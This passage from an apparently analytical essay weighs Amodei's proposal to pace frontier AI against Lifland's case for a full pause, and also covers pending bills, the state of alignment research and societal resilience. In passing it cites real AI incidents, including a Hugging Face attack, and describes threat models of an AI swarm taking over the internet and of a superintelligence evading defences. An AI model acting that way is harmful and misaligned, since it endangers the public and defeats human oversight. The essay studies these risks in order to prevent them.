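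Lifland's estimates depend on generous assumptions. They assume that the 60-to-90-day rule starts in January 2027, which no legislature could now manage, and that it applies to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by improving its models in many small steps. The 14-day figures assume that a company keeps up the practice throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, but Anthropic has promised only to try it. All the figures are medians of very wide distributions.

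Even so, they allow a rough comparison with the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. A two-month delay is a sixth of one year, and the rest would have to come from a longer wait or from thresholds that nobody has yet set.

### The case for a full pause

Lifland supports the first three principles and likes the waiting period, but thinks the plan as a whole is too weak. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing how to align a superintelligence, even with AI to help them. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so an international agreement will probably be necessary, and Amodei hardly mentioned one in November.

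Lifland would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to convince China that the US is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown, perhaps through a treaty like the one the MIRI researchers drafted. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume development as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down.

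Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if he ever came to believe otherwise.

The first reason is an argument against a pause by the United States alone. It is a weak objection to Lifland's plan, which would end the pause if China refused to join, although even a short pause would use up some of the American lead. According to Diario TI, Amodei estimates that American laboratories are sometimes 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The lead may be shorter on some tasks, since Hot Air reports that a Chinese model released in November scored within a point of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. These figures are also a problem for Amodei, because a lead of 6 to 12 months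 is too short for a year or two of pacing unless China slows down as well, by agreement or for lack of chips.

Amodei's belief that developers can build AI safely matters more. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei never explained why he believes this or how he would find out if he were wrong. Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that every relevant country joined. If Amodei would not, then China is not the real obstacle to his supporting a pause.

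The two sides also disagree about how to slow AI. Lifland's group would cap the computing power that companies devote to AI research, whereas Amodei would block particular models whose safety had not kept pace with their abilities. A cap slows harmless work along with dangerous work, and companies can partly offset it by using their computers more efficiently, but inspectors can check compliance by counting computers. Blocking a model requires somebody to judge whether it is safe, and Lifland expects endless disputes about that because the science of assessing these risks is immature. He still thinks the government should have the power to block models, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh risks that fall mostly on other people.

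Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that in Congress, Casar answered Amodei's essay by repeating his demand for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control". The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, is closer to pacing. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reported that most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would not apply until the middle of 2028, long after Amodei expects a swarm to become capable of taking over the internet.

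### What research could do with the time

Delay reduces the danger from AI only if safety research progresses in the meantime, as the timing illustration showed. Researchers now have plenty to study, but there are reasons to doubt that a few months would be enough.

Safety researchers can study real failures such as the Hugging Face attack. Similar but less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including Anthropic, as Amodei acknowledged. Researchers can look for what in a model's training led to the behaviour and test whether a change prevents it, which nobody could do with an imagined superintelligence. A fix that works on today's models might still fail on a much more capable one.

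Anthropic is using only part of its own delay for alignment work. Business Today reports that the company is reviewing its training data for that purpose, has set up restricted computing systems, and is replacing outside software with its own. The last two measures make a model harder to steal, which matters because a thief would ignore any waiting period, but they do not make the model's aims any safer.

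Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), written for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Some methods may still carry over to new situations, even if most do not. Finding out which ones do, and why, is the sort of work Amodei wants to make time for, and it requires capable models to experiment on.

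Unreliable alignment methods make Amodei's fifth principle hard to apply. A regulator who demanded convincing proof of safety might have to block nearly every new frontier model, which would pause development instead of pacing it.

Companies hope to get more safety research done in the available time by having AI do much of it. Lifland calls these plans nebulous and does not expect a year or two to be enough, even with AI's help.

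If AI proves good at this work, the waiting period would also help by letting safety researchers use each new model before capabilities researchers do. The exemption for safety work could then be among the most useful parts of Amodei's proposal, because it would speed up safety research while the wait slowed capabilities research.

### Resilience

Some researchers doubt that the speed of AI development should be the main concern. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research but do not assume this leads to superintelligence. They think people and organizations change slowly, and that this will determine the pace of AI's effects more than the models' abilities will. They therefore recommend reforming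 institutions and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against the risks.

Resilience means that society can withstand an attack or an accident and recover from it. Examples include repairing flaws in the software that runs hospitals and power stations, and stockpiling protective equipment against a new disease. Its great advantage over alignment and pacing is that it does not require every developer to behave well. A patched computer resists intrusion whether the intruder is an AI model from a careful American company, a model from a careless one, or a criminal using a stolen model.

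Resilience works best against harms that people survive. A society can recover from a damaged internet, and defences can stop some pathogens, but resilience offers little protection against a superintelligence trying to get around it. Kapoor and his colleagues give that scenario less weight than Lifland does, which accounts for much of the difference between their recommendations.

They also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. If they are right, AI may speed up capabilities research more than safety research, because a developer can easily check whether a program runs faster but not whether a model's values are sound. That would be a reason to slow capabilities research, even for someone who doubts that superintelligence is near. Slowing frontier AI would also give more time to build resilience. An AI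 can find a flaw in a hospital's software in minutes, but the hospital may take months to replace the software.
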